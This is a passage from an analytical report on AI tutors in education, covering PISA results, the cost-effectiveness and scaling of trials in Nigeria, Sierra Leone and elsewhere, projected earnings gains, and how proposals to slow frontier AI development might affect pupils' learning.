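The link between drafting with AI and scores also changes direction from country to country. Pupils who regularly drafted with AI scored 36 points lower than others in New Zealand and 29 points lower in Canada, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. If drafting with AI had the same effect on learning everywhere, the direction would probably not change. Perhaps chatbots attract mainly struggling pupils in some school systems and ambitious ones in others, or perhaps teachers in Thailand and Macao set drafting tasks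 that leave more of the thinking to the pupil. The PISA data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Lessons in checking what AI produces

Around six in ten pupils in OECD countries said their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. Among daily users of AI, those who regularly did such exercises scored 13 points higher in science than those who did not, according to The Star. Dang and Nguyen's idea of a judgement burden would predict this, since learners need to be able to check a chatbot's answers before they can learn safely from it.

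But pupils from poorer families were less likely to get these lessons, so part of the 13 points may reflect who gets them. When the OECD looked at all pupils and allowed for family background and the mix of pupils in each school, those who had judged AI output at school did not score higher. Either the lessons help only pupils who use AI a lot, or they are a sign of a good school. Schleicher worries about a new AI divide, and that worry holds in either case because richer and poorer pupils differ in both the AI tools they have and the teaching that goes with them. Toyama's amplification theory also predicts such a divide.

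### Did AI cost richer pupils more?

Richer pupils use AI more, and their scores have fallen most. According to the OECD, mathematics scores in its member countries fell 14 points between 2022 and 2025 among the most advantaged quarter of pupils, while the change among the most disadvantaged quarter was too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern alone does not show that AI caused the decline or narrowed the gap between rich and poor pupils.

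Schleicher reports that the reading gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils shrank from 88 points in 2018 to 77 in 2025, a period that starts well before chatbots. Between 2022 and 2025, scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils and 4 among disadvantaged ones, which narrowed the gap by 16. If both figures cover the same countries, the gap must have grown by about 5 points up to 2022, and all of the narrowing came afterwards, in the years when pupils took up ChatGPT.

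The size of the loss in science is harder to explain by drafting with AI. Advantaged pupils lost 8 points while disadvantaged pupils held steady. Even if AI caused the entire 28-point difference between daily drafters and pupils who never draft with AI, the share of daily drafters would have to be 29 percentage points higher among advantaged pupils than among disadvantaged ones to explain that loss (8/28 ≈ 0.29). Only about a fifth of all pupils use AI almost daily for anything. A more believable but still generous split would be 30% of advantaged pupils and 10% of disadvantaged pupils. Drafting would then explain 5.6 points, about 70% of the loss, if AI caused the whole difference, or 2.8 points, about a third, if it caused half.

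Counting all users instead of only daily ones does not help the argument. Schleicher puts non-users about 20 points ahead of users on average across drafting, summarising and research. At that rate, the argument would require AI use to be 40 percentage points more common among advantaged pupils, which is unlikely because 86% of all pupils use AI for something.

Countries offer another rough check. If drafting with AI had lowered scores by much, the systems where pupils do it most should have fallen furthest. Schleicher's figures show the reverse:

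| Change in average score, 2022 to 2025 | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|
| *Over 40% draft with AI at least weekly* | | |
| Macao | −9 | −2 |
| Thailand | +13 | +23 |
| Philippines | +20 | +17 |
| Ukraine (17 of 27 regions) | −8 | −1 |
| Saudi Arabia | +5 | +23 |
| Türkiye | +16 | +18 |
| Singapore | −8 | −2 |
| Mongolia | −4 | +12 |
| United Arab Emirates | +15 | +26 |
| *Pupils use AI less* | | |
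| Japan | −13 | −9 |
| Estonia | −12 | +1 |
| *OECD average* | −14 | −3 |

All nine heavy-use systems did better than the OECD average in both subjects. This doesn't prove that AI helped them, because many started from low scores and had more room to improve, and they might have improved more without chatbots. Viet Nam, the heaviest user, has no comparable score for 2022. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots are the main reason reading scores fell sharply in rich countries.

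Other changes could have hurt advantaged pupils. The OECD finds that performance began to weaken before the pandemic in many countries. The share of quick, wrong answers on reading questions nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025, and the share of pupils who spend more than an hour a day on social networks has grown by almost six percentage points since 2022. Pupils also said they tried less hard on the 2025 test than on earlier ones. If effort fell more among advantaged pupils, part of their drop in scores would reflect less interest in the test. Schleicher also links falls in PISA reading to earlier falls among nine- and ten-year-olds, but that comparison relies mainly on children who were tested in 2016 and took PISA in 2022, so it cannot explain the drop since 2022.

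It remains possible after these checks that advantaged pupils lose more from the same amount of AI use, because the work it replaces taught them more. A child who used to write careful essays, with a parent reading them over, loses more when a chatbot writes the draft than a child who used to copy from a friend. Homework time in OECD countries fell by 11% between 2022 and 2025, to 1.4 hours a day, which is consistent with this explanation. PISA doesn't have the data to test it, which would require scores for the same pupils before and after they began using AI and a record of what they stopped doing.

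## Costs and results when programmes grow

A ministry choosing between programmes needs to know their costs as well as their effects. The Copilot sessions in Nigeria raised English scores by 0.24 SD, while the median programme of detailed lesson plans raises scores by 0.13 SD. But if the lesson plans cost a fifth as much per child, the same budget would reach five times as many children and produce more learning in total.

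### Learning per $100

Economists who compare education programmes often use learning-adjusted years of schooling. One such year is the amount a pupil learns in a year in a benchmark school system, one of the best in the world. Programmes can add these years by keeping children in school longer or by teaching them more while they are there. For example, a scholarship that keeps a girl in school for an extra year adds 0.5 learning-adjusted years if pupils in her country learn half as much per year as those in the benchmark system. If a tutor raises her test score instead, researchers divide her gain by the amount a pupil in the benchmark system gains in a year. Either way, they then use the cost per child to calculate the learning-adjusted years gained per $100.

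Angrist, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently?*, applied this measure to 150 evaluations in 46 countries. Some of the most cost-effective programmes delivered about three learning-adjusted years per $100, while other classes of programme delivered none. The 2025 journal version covers more than 200 evaluations. Its list of the most cost-effective approaches includes structured lesson plans and teaching by level, which groups children by what they can do rather than by grade.

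De Simone and colleagues calculate that the Nigerian programme produced 3.2 years per $100, which seems to put it level with the very best. But they are counting ordinary Nigerian school years, in which pupils learn little. The same result looks quite different in other units:

| Where the school year takes place | Learning in one year | 0.24 SD equals | Years per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.16 SD | 1.5 years | 3.2 |
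| Finland and Texas | 0.3 SD | 0.8 years | 1.6 |
| Benchmark for learning-adjusted years | 0.8 SD | 0.3 years | 0.6 |

(The benchmark pace is the one implied by De Simone and colleagues' own conversion of 0.24 SD into 0.3 years.)

The figure to compare with Angrist and Evans's three is therefore 0.6. De Simone and colleagues also give a figure of 1.9, which assumes that pupils keep the full gain for their three remaining years of school. It is odd that the benchmark pace is more than twice Finland's, but the ranking does not change if researchers use the same benchmark for every programme.

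### What the Nigerian budget counts

The pilot cost $31,669 for 657 pupils, or $48 each. That is more than the Gyan Shala schools in Gujarat spent per pupil in a year, though that was two decades earlier. The largest item was writing the session materials, at $9,900, followed by training tutors, at $5,400. Stipends and transport for the 55 tutors and monitors came to only $1,964, or about $36 each.

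De Simone and colleagues counted only the wear on the computers during the pilot and left out electricity and school buildings. The labs already existed, and Copilot was free.

A ministry without computer labs would pay more. Groups of 30 pupils working in pairs need 15 computers, so nine schools need 135. At $200 each, the price governments paid for One Laptop per Child machines, that is $27,000, almost as much as the whole pilot. If the ministry bought them for these 657 pupils alone, the cost would rise to $89 per pupil and the result would fall from 3.2 Nigerian years per $100 to 1.7. If the machines lasted four years and served a new group of the same size each year, the result would be 2.6. Paying for internet routers and a power supply would lower both results.

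Free access to the model also matters, but how much depends on what a company might later charge. A fee of $1 per pupil per month would add less than $2 to the cost of a six-week course. At $20 a month, a common price for a personal subscription, the cost would rise to about $76 and the result would fall to 2.0.

Growth also makes some things cheaper. Fixed costs such as writing the materials made up 43% of the budget, and a ministry could spread them over many more pupils. The remaining costs come to $27 per pupil. (De Simone and colleagues also mention a marginal cost of $9, but the costs they list as variable add up to $27.)

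The effect could well halve as the programme grows. In the Nigerian trial, the gain in the total score halved when the researchers left out the largest school, and in large American tutoring programmes the effects were a third to a half of those in the full set of trials. If the effect halved and the cost stayed at $48, the programme would yield 1.6 Nigerian years per $100. If the cost also fell to $27, it would yield 2.8, close to the published figure. A large programme could therefore be good value for money even if it did much less for each child than the pilot did.

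A ministry that wants the most learning per $100 would start with schools that already have computers and power, because reaching a pupil there costs about half as much. Within those schools, the same $48 bought about half as much learning for a pupil one SD below average as for the average pupil. Unless the ministry pays more for gains among poorer and weaker pupils, seeking the cheapest gains could widen the gaps in learning both between rich and poor and between strong and weak pupils.

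### Other ways to spend the money

The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel (GEEAP), a group of researchers and practitioners convened by the World Bank, UNICEF and the British government, rates education programmes for poorer countries in a list called "Smart Buys". As of July 2026, the newest edition was *Cost-effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning* (2023). The panel reviewed more than 550 evaluations, but only 120 included costs, so many of its judgements rely on the costs of similar programmes. It gave more weight to programmes that had worked in hundreds of schools or across a whole system.

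| Programme | Measured gain | Rating in 2023 | Learning-adjusted years per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured lesson plans | 0.13 SD (median) | Great buy | Among the best |
| Teaching by level | Varies | Great buy | Among the best |
| Phone tutoring by people, five countries | 0.30 to 0.35 SD | Promising, limited evidence | Up to 4 |
| Mindspark in Rajasthan's schools | 0.22 SD in maths, 0.20 SD in Hindi | Promising, limited evidence | Below 1.7 in maths |
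| Copilot sessions in Nigeria | 0.24 SD in English | Not rated | 0.6, or 1.9 if the gain lasts |
| Laptops alone, Peru | None | Bad buy | 0 |

The phone tutoring figure of four years per $100 comes from the researchers who ran the trials. A gain of 0.30 to 0.35 SD is about 0.4 benchmark years, so the figure implies a cost of around $10 per child. That is plausible for eight short calls on phones families already own.

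The figure for Mindspark is an upper limit. A lab assistant paid $150 a month and shared among about 160 pupils costs roughly $17 per pupil over 18 months, before laptops, batteries and software, though the same money also paid for the gain in Hindi. The after-school version in Delhi had larger effects but had to pay for all its premises and staff, whereas schools in Rajasthan already had the rooms.

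Lesson plans have a smaller effect than the Nigerian sessions, but they need no devices. With an effect of 0.13 SD, they would match the Nigerian sessions' 0.6 years per $100 if they cost $26 a pupil, and would reach three years per $100 at about $5 a pupil. GEEAP describes their cost as relatively low and reports that Kenya has introduced them nationwide.

The panel may be biased because some of its members helped to develop or test the programmes it rates. Rukmini Banerji heads Pratham, the Indian charity that developed the best-known form of teaching by level. But Karthik Muralidharan, who co-led the trials of Mindspark, an adaptive software programme, is also a member, and the panel put adaptive software two tiers below teaching by level.

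AI tutors are not on the list because their trials came later. By the panel's criteria they would probably join adaptive software in the "promising" tier, since no trial has yet tested an AI tutor in hundreds of schools. The panel recommends adaptive software only where schools already have the hardware, and advises governments without it to spend the money on other programmes first. That advice would apply more to an AI tutor that needs a computer lab than to one that works on a family's phone.

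### Why effects shrink

The median randomized trial in poorer countries finds a gain of 0.10 SD, according to a review that De Simone and colleagues cite. The Nigerian result is larger than those of 80% of these trials. Unusually large results tend to shrink when a trial is repeated, partly because chance helped produce them. Four features of the Nigerian trial make a further drop likely.

Only 52% of the eligible pupils volunteered. If a ministry offered the course to everyone and the same share attended, the average gain across the year group would be 0.12 SD. The cost per attending pupil would not change, so the programme would look just as efficient while having half the effect on the national average. A compulsory course would reach the other half, but they might learn less from it.

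The pilot also had closer supervision than most ministries provide, with about one adult for every 12 pupils. Monitors recorded attendance, power cuts and engagement at each session, so organisers could deal with problems promptly.

The trial was also too short to show whether the gain lasts. Its main test covered topics the pupils had just studied, while governments usually judge programmes by broader exams. On the schools' own exam, the gain was a little smaller.

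A programme can also lose its effect when a government runs it, as happened with contract teachers in Kenya. Researchers had found that pupils learned more from locally hired teachers on short contracts than from regular teachers, and the government planned to hire thousands of contract teachers. The economist Tessa Bold and colleagues then ran a trial in which a lottery decided whether a charity or the government would manage the new teachers, who all had identical contracts. Test scores rose in the schools where the charity was in charge and did not change where the government was. Bold and colleagues attribute the difference to delays and political opposition, not to the teachers. GEEAP adds that many of the teachers went unpaid for months and that the government came under pressure to make them permanent.

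The contract teachers' lessons themselves still worked. An AI tutor would avoid part of this problem, since unions and late salaries don't affect software. But the adults who run the sessions must still be paid, and the Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh trials suggest that use drops quickly without these adults.

Large programmes can succeed. During the recovery from the pandemic, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu recruited more than 200,000 volunteers to give after-school lessons to over 3 million children. GEEAP judges the scheme effective and cost-effective. It also narrowed gaps, because children from poorer families were more likely to attend. Free online courses show the opposite pattern. A plausible reason for the difference is that volunteers from the neighbourhood came to teach the children, who did not have to find the lessons themselves.

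De Simone and colleagues expect that better models and better organisation could make later versions of their programme more effective. This is possible, and models have improved since 2024, but none of the four features above depends on how capable the model is. Researchers know much more about which programmes work in trials than about how governments can keep them working. *Shifting Global Education Research to Work at Scale* (September 2026), from the Oxford research centre CSAE, reports that Noam Angrist and others have called on their field to concentrate on that question.

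### Governments that have gone ahead

Some governments have committed to large AI tutoring programmes before knowing how well they work at that scale. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the government of El Salvador announced that they would bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. They set targets for how many pupils the programme would reach, but not for how much pupils would learn.

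Other agreements have been narrower. In November 2025 Anthropic, the government of Rwanda and the African training company ALX announced a learning assistant built on Claude and training for up to 2,000 Rwandan teachers. Most of the learners would be young adults on ALX's courses, not schoolchildren. In August 2025 OpenAI said it would work with government bodies to distribute about half a million ChatGPT licences to teachers and students in India.

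In agreements like these, the company usually supplies the software and the government supplies the schools. That keeps the initial price low, but software was a small part of the cost in Nigeria too. The government still has to pay for devices, connections, training and supervision, and it may find the software hard to replace when the terms change. The number of pupils with accounts is also not very informative, as Khanmigo's records in Tennessee showed.

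Older software programmes offer better evidence about what happens nationally. Uruguay made adaptive maths software available across its school system. GEEAP reports signs that scores rose, and rose more among disadvantaged pupils. De Simone and colleagues put the gain at 0.2 SD, though that figure does not come from a randomized trial. The Chinese government's programme had no effect, and Andhra Pradesh's large gain may come from unusually keen schools.

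El Salvador could do better than any of these at little cost. It can't equip 5,000 schools at once, so it could choose the first ones by lottery, as Peru did with its laptops, and test pupils in both groups of schools before equipping the rest. This would be the largest randomized trial of an AI tutor so far. If officials instead choose the first schools by readiness, a comparison will mostly show that well-equipped schools have higher scores.

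### From test scores to pay

Test scores matter to a poor family partly because they may lead to better jobs. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each participant will earn $7,767 to $12,517 more over a lifetime, in present value, which is 161 to 260 times the $48 cost. They put the return on intensive tutoring in the United States at 2.4 to 8 times its cost.

The calculation has four steps:

1. A gain of 0.24 SD in English raises pay by 14%. There are no suitable data for Nigeria, so this figure comes from Kenya.
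2. Applied to the average Nigerian's income from work, 14% is worth $392 to $630 a year. The range reflects two estimates of labour's share of national income.
3. The pupil starts work at 20 and receives this extra income for 40 years.
4. Future income counts for 3% less with each year of delay.

The first step is the most doubtful. It implies that a worker who scores one SD higher earns nearly 60% more. The Kenyan figure comes from comparing city adults who read well with those who read badly, but good readers also tend to have richer parents, better contacts and more years of school, so only part of their higher pay is due to reading. Per equivalent year of schooling, the estimate is about 9%, close to the world average in a long-running review by the economists George Psacharopoulos and Harry Patrinos. But their figure is for real years at school, which also bring certificates that employers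 recognise, while six weeks with a chatbot brings none unless the extra English helps a pupil pass an exam.

The second step seems to mix two kinds of dollar. The calculation matches an output of roughly $6,000 per Nigerian, which is in purchasing-power dollars, adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. The costs are in ordinary dollars, converted at the market rate of 1,400 naira to the dollar. At that rate, Nigerian incomes are at most about a quarter as large, so using ordinary dollars throughout would cut the ratio to a quarter of the published one or less.

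The third step assumes that none of the gain fades. Pupils in Rajasthan kept about 65% of their advantage from one year to the next. At that rate, a 15-year-old would have 12% of it left at 20. These corrections multiply:

| Assumption, each added to those above it | Benefit for each $1 spent |
|---|---|
| As published | $161 to $260 |
| The effect is half as large | $80 to $130 |
| Incomes are in market dollars, at a quarter of the published value | $20 to $33 |
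| The ministry buys computers for this group alone, at $89 per pupil | $11 to $18 |
| 65% of the gain survives each year until age 20 | $1.30 to $2 |

The bottom row is a pessimistic case rather than a forecast, and its last assumption is the least certain. A programme can change people's lives even if the gain in test scores disappears, for example by getting a pupil into the next stage of school. Findings from long-term studies differ on how common this is. GEEAP reports that a programme of home visits to young children in Jamaica raised their earnings as adults, while a similar one in Colombia had no remaining benefits after two years. No AI tutor has been in use long enough for studies to follow its pupils into work.

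Even in the pessimistic case, the programme roughly pays for itself, so it may well be worth funding. But the published ratio is a poor guide to how it compares with the alternatives. A cheap programme with a small, lasting effect could easily be better value.

### Whether the skills keep their value

Pupils who were 15 in 2024 will work until about 2069. De Simone and colleagues assume English will earn them the same premium throughout. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that AI may lower the pay for the same skills it makes easier to teach. Coding is his main example, because AI tutors help beginners learn to program while AI coding assistants take over beginners' work.

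In one mathematical model, a planner divides pupils' time between skills. AI makes some skills quicker to teach, so a planner who looks only at learning per hour gives them more time. A planner who also foresaw AI's effect on wages would give them less, because by the time the pupils start work, AI will be doing much of the work that uses those skills. The gap between the two plans grows as AI spreads through the economy, and grows further when the model includes qualities such as persistence, which schools seldom test and which pupils may develop by struggling with hard problems. The experiment in which people gave up sooner after losing their AI assistant gives some support to the concern about persistence.

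The result depends on the assumption that the skills AI teaches well are also the ones it replaces. Peterson tested this with a small survey. Twenty educators rated how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, and a language model ranked the same skills by how far AI could replace them at work within five to ten years. Across the 90 rated skills, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.377, which means they put a random pair of skills in the same order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Skills with clear rules and checkable answers ranked high on both.

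This is weak evidence about wages, because one ranking comes from the opinions of a convenience sample of educators and the other is a language model's forecast. The pattern is still plausible, since a task with checkable answers is easier both to drill and to automate. The model's assumptions determine the direction of its result, so the result can't show how large the problem is or whether real school systems make this mistake.

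The possible loss is easier to bound. If the premium for English vanished after ten years of work, a pupil would keep about 37% of its lifetime value, because early income counts for more. If it only halved then, the pupil would keep 68%. Either loss is smaller than the combined loss from halving the effect and putting incomes in market dollars. So Peterson's argument alone would not overturn the case for the Nigerian programme, though it would weaken a case that was already marginal.

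The argument also applies unevenly. In one version of the model, AI makes basic competence in a skill more valuable and intermediate competence less valuable, so a school does best to teach either the basics or advanced work. If reading follows this pattern, teaching a 10-year-old to understand a simple text is a safer investment than preparing a 15-year-old for a grammar exam. Most AI tutor trials have involved teenagers, while the phone lessons and the best-rated programmes on GEEAP's list are aimed mainly at younger children.

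## Would slower AI development delay these benefits?

Children go through school only once, so pupils who leave before better AI tutors arrive miss the chance to use them there. Some advocates of fast AI development therefore count tutoring among the benefits that a slowdown would delay. How much pupils would lose from a slowdown depends on how much of the benefit requires models that do not exist yet.

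### How tutoring enters the debate

In a June 2023 essay opposing limits on AI, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful" (quoted in Prakash, 2023). He made a harsher argument in a manifesto that October. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he wrote that AI might save lives, so a pause that costs preventable deaths "is a form of murder". The same reasoning can be applied to tutoring, though the harm is less serious. If AI tutors are coming, whoever delays them is responsible for the learning that students miss while they wait.

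Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar promise in 2024, that children would have virtual tutors "in any subject, in any language, and at whatever pace they need" (Reece, *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age*, 2024). He also argued for building quickly to keep AI affordable, warning that without enough chips and energy it would become "mostly a tool for rich people" (Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). If he is right, building slowly could widen skill gaps as well as delay the benefits.

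Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more guarded in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes what AI might achieve in health, neuroscience, poverty, governance and work. It has no section on education, though Amodei imagines an "AI coach" that studies how people behave and helps them do better. He was less confident that AI could reduce inequality than that it could invent new technology, and he expected that people who are behind "won't fully catch up" in the first few years.

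By 2026 the debate had moved from whether to slow AI development to how, and tutoring had become a minor part of it. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its central sentence, that society "may need the option to buy time" to realise AI's potential. The signatories thus treat a slowdown as a way to get AI's benefits rather than give them up.

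*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower gains in capability. Amodei still thought that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", which he described as cures for disease, economic growth, and a revival of democracy and freedom. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues against stopping altogether because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Its opening examples of benefits are medicine, science, poverty reduction and quality of life. Mowshowitz, who supports slowing down, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts AI's great potential instead of arguing for it.

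Others want a much longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers want to give the world more time to prepare. An AI tutor can explain fractions well without being superintelligent, so an argument for delaying superintelligence is not necessarily an argument for delaying AI tutors.

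### Pausing training and restricting use

Governments and companies can slow AI by delaying the training of new frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), keeping finished models off the market, or restricting how people use models already on sale, such as by banning chatbots for children. Of these, only restrictions on use take away a tutor that a pupil already has.

Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and better alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. No incident had prompted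 the delay.

Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can use Anthropic's current models as before. Rori, the maths tutor in Ghana, and the learning assistant that Anthropic is helping to provide in Rwanda both run on Claude, so at most, the delay may push back their next upgrades by about six weeks.

Even that may overstate the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The setback is so short because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime. Lifland is estimating when a capability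 arrives, which matters more to a pupil than the commercial race Amodei is describing.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also paused the launch of new models. A launch pause could affect schools sooner than a training delay, because it keeps pupils from using a better model that already exists. Lotz also describes an experimental rule that makes Anthropic wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. This rule slows later models but does not keep the new one from schools.

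In the Sierra Leone trial, Gemini's minimum age of 13 removed whole classes of younger children from the programme. There may be good reasons for the age limit, but it shows that a restriction on use can affect pupils much more directly than Anthropic's training delay, which has removed no pupils.

Some of the strictest proposals for slowing AI would not require schools to stop using AI tutors that work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep access to current, safe applications. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Mowshowitz thinks safeguards solve most of the problems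 with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

### Have better models produced bigger gains?

If capability drives learning, pupils should have gained more from later models than from earlier ones. The trials so far give little sign of this:

| Programme | Language model | Gain | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindspark, Rajasthan, 18 months | None | 0.22 SD in maths | about 0.002 SD |
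| Khan Academy practice, United States (not randomized) | None | | 0.005 to 0.009 SD |
| Copilot, Nigeria, 2024 | GPT-4 | 0.24 SD in English | 0.017 SD |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | 0.26 SD in maths | 0.016 SD |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee, second year | GPT-4 at its 2023 launch | 0.08 SD in maths | 0.007 SD |

(The hourly figure for Mindspark assumes that schools kept to the maths timetable for 50 weeks.)

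Ranking the models by this table would be a mistake, because the studies differed in ways that could easily hide a real improvement in the models or create the appearance of one. Mindspark's advantage per hour looks an eighth as large as Gemini's, yet its pupils finished with nearly the same total advantage. They used it for much longer, took a broader test and had time to forget some of what they had learned. The comparison pupils had no extra sessions in Nigeria, ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone and other practice software in most Tennessee schools.

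The Sierra Leone trial came closest to comparing two generations in one place. Google updated Gemini on 18 November 2025, so pupils used version 2.5 Pro for about six weeks and 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google and Fab AI chose not to evaluate a single generation because they wanted the trial to resemble an ordinary classroom, where people use whatever version is current. Every Gemini class switched at the same time and took one final test, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two versions.

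Even a large improvement would have been hard to detect. If pupils had learned 50% more per week with the newer model than with the older one, they would have gained about 17% more over the nine weeks than with the older model alone, or 0.26 SD instead of 0.22. The trial's margin of error was several times larger than that difference.

A proper test would give classes in the same schools the same lessons with different models, and it would have to be very large. With 48 classes, the Sierra Leone trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.257 SD. The number of classes needed grows roughly with the square of the precision required, so detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 26 times as many, or nearly 1,300 classes. An online platform such as Eedi could run a cheaper version by assigning models to pupils at random and comparing their answers to the next question, but that would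 not measure what they know at the end of the year.

There is better evidence that a tutor's design matters when its model stays the same. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot harmed exam scores and the hint-giving one hardly did, though both ran on GPT-4. But the hints depended on solutions written into the chatbot's instructions. A newer model that gets school maths right would need less of this preparation, so AI progress may make a good design easier to copy.

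Eedi's British trial may be another reason to expect only modest gains from better models. If a supervised AI could already do about as well as a human tutor in mid-2025, a better model has less room to improve the conversation, though it might still persuade more children to start one.

### What newer models could add

Altman's argument is about price, and it has some force. On the Nigerian programme's budget, cutting the subscription from $20 a month to $1 would raise the result from 2.0 Nigerian school years of learning per $100 to about 3.1. Cuts below $1 would save almost nothing more. The chips and energy that Altman wants can also run existing models. A pause in training might free some chips for tutoring, although companies that expected to train fewer models might build fewer data centres.

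Chatbots can already talk, so much of the remaining work on speech is getting them to understand young children in noisy rooms. Supporting Krio and Hausa is harder, because developers lack recordings as well as text. Amodei's 2024 essay lists a lack of data as one limit on what intelligence can do. A more capable model may learn a language from fewer examples, but paying people to record and transcribe Krio would help whichever model a ministry chose.

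A model that runs offline would be useful in schools that have some electricity but no reliable internet. Developers can make one by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and today's large models are already good enough at primary arithmetic for this. A limit on the scale of training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, could still allow such work. But regulators might restrict research on training models with less compute, because it would let a developer build a dangerous model while staying under the limit. That restriction would also slow some of the work on offline models for schools.

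Better models could help most with motivation. In their Tennessee study, Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the "binding constraint appears to be engagement". A model that detected boredom as well as a good teacher does might keep more children talking. Unlike Eedi's model, it might also not need human supervisors to correct its pace.

The phone lessons that Angrist and colleagues tested suggest that AI tutors may have a lot of room to improve. The human tutors on those calls produced roughly ten times the hourly gain of the AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and the narrow tests and closed schools may not explain the whole difference. If a future model could teach as well over an ordinary call, most of its benefit would depend on further AI progress. But the calls worked partly because a person arranged them with the parents.

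### What a new model cannot supply

In a 2024 essay, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things are in short supply. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He was not writing about schools, but the same reasoning applies to them. A better model does nothing for a class without electricity, or for a class whose teacher cancels the session that day. Amodei also lists the speed of the outside world and constraints from people as limits. In education, children need months to master fractions, and ministries, unions and exam boards change timetables slowly.

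The Google and Fab AI team takes a similar view of the pupils who are furthest behind. It writes that larger gains for these pupils "will not come for free" from better accuracy, explanation or personalisation, and it wants to work instead on teaching methods, classroom activities and relationships with pupils. It also says that teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's. These are judgements rather than findings, since the trial did not compare models or remove the teachers. They are still more persuasive than they would be from a critic, because the team has a commercial reason to credit the model.

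New AI models are easier to deliver to schools than the other improvements a ministry might make. When Google updated Gemini, pupils in Port Loko got the new version during the same term, without new equipment or training. Connecting every school to electricity, by contrast, could take decades. A school needs power, devices and an adult to run the sessions before it can benefit from an upgrade, so the schools that already have these would lose the most from a delay in frontier models.

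### What a year's delay might cost

A simple formula shows what the disagreement turns on:

loss = pupils × gain × share of the gain that needs models not yet built × years of delay

Suppose 10 million pupils use AI tutors. Each gains 0.15 standard deviations (SD) a year with today's models and would gain 0.20 SD with better ones, so a quarter of the larger gain depends on the better models. Delaying those models by a year would reduce the total gain by 10 million × 0.05, or 0.5 million pupil-SD, where one pupil-SD is one pupil gaining one SD. If today's models could already deliver the full 0.20 SD, the delay would not reduce the gain.

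Suppose the 10 million are 30% of the pupils who have access. Doubling uptake to 60% with today's tutors would add 10 million pupils at 0.15 SD each, or 1.5 million pupil-SD, which is three times the loss from the delay. Raising uptake to 40% would make up for that loss. The extra pupils would probably be less motivated, but if they gained only half as much, doubling uptake would still add 0.75 million pupil-SD.

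The same assumptions give a rough price for the measures under discussion:

| Measure | Length of the delay | Loss, in pupil-SD |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay, by Lifland's estimate | 2 to 3 days | about 3,000 to 4,000 |
| The same delay, counted in full | 6 weeks | about 58,000 |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use new models in AI research | 3.5 to 5 months | about 150,000 to 210,000 |
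| No better models for a year | 1 year | 500,000 |
| No AI tutors at all for a year | 1 year | 2 million |

(The first row treats the setback as if every developer's models slipped by as much as Anthropic's. The third uses Lifland's estimate of how far such a wait would push back the automation of nearly all office work. He did not estimate the effect on tutoring.)

Without any AI tutors, students would lose the whole 0.20 SD gain, four times what they would lose by going a year without better ones. Schools could reduce that loss by switching to adaptive software, which needs no language model and did about as well in Rajasthan.

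Ordinary management decisions can affect learning as much as a slowdown. Use of Mindspark fell by about 15% in the year when lab assistants in Rajasthan each had to cover several schools. If 10 million pupils used their AI tutors 15% less and learned 15% less as a result, they would lose 225,000 pupil-SD, more than the loss from the waiting period in the table.

The 25% is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. A delay would lose more than doubling uptake would add only if the new models more than doubled what pupils now gain. If they raised the gain from 0.15 to 0.40 SD, for instance, a one-year delay would lose 2.5 million pupil-SD, while doubling uptake would add 1.5 million. The trials give no reason to expect such a jump from the next model, but human phone tutors' results make it hard to rule out for some later one.

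The effects of uptake and model quality also multiply. If a better model attracted more pupils and taught each of them more, delay would cause a larger loss than the formula suggests, unless the share included both effects. And if a country had already doubled its uptake, it would lose 1 million pupil-SD from a year's delay instead of 0.5 million.

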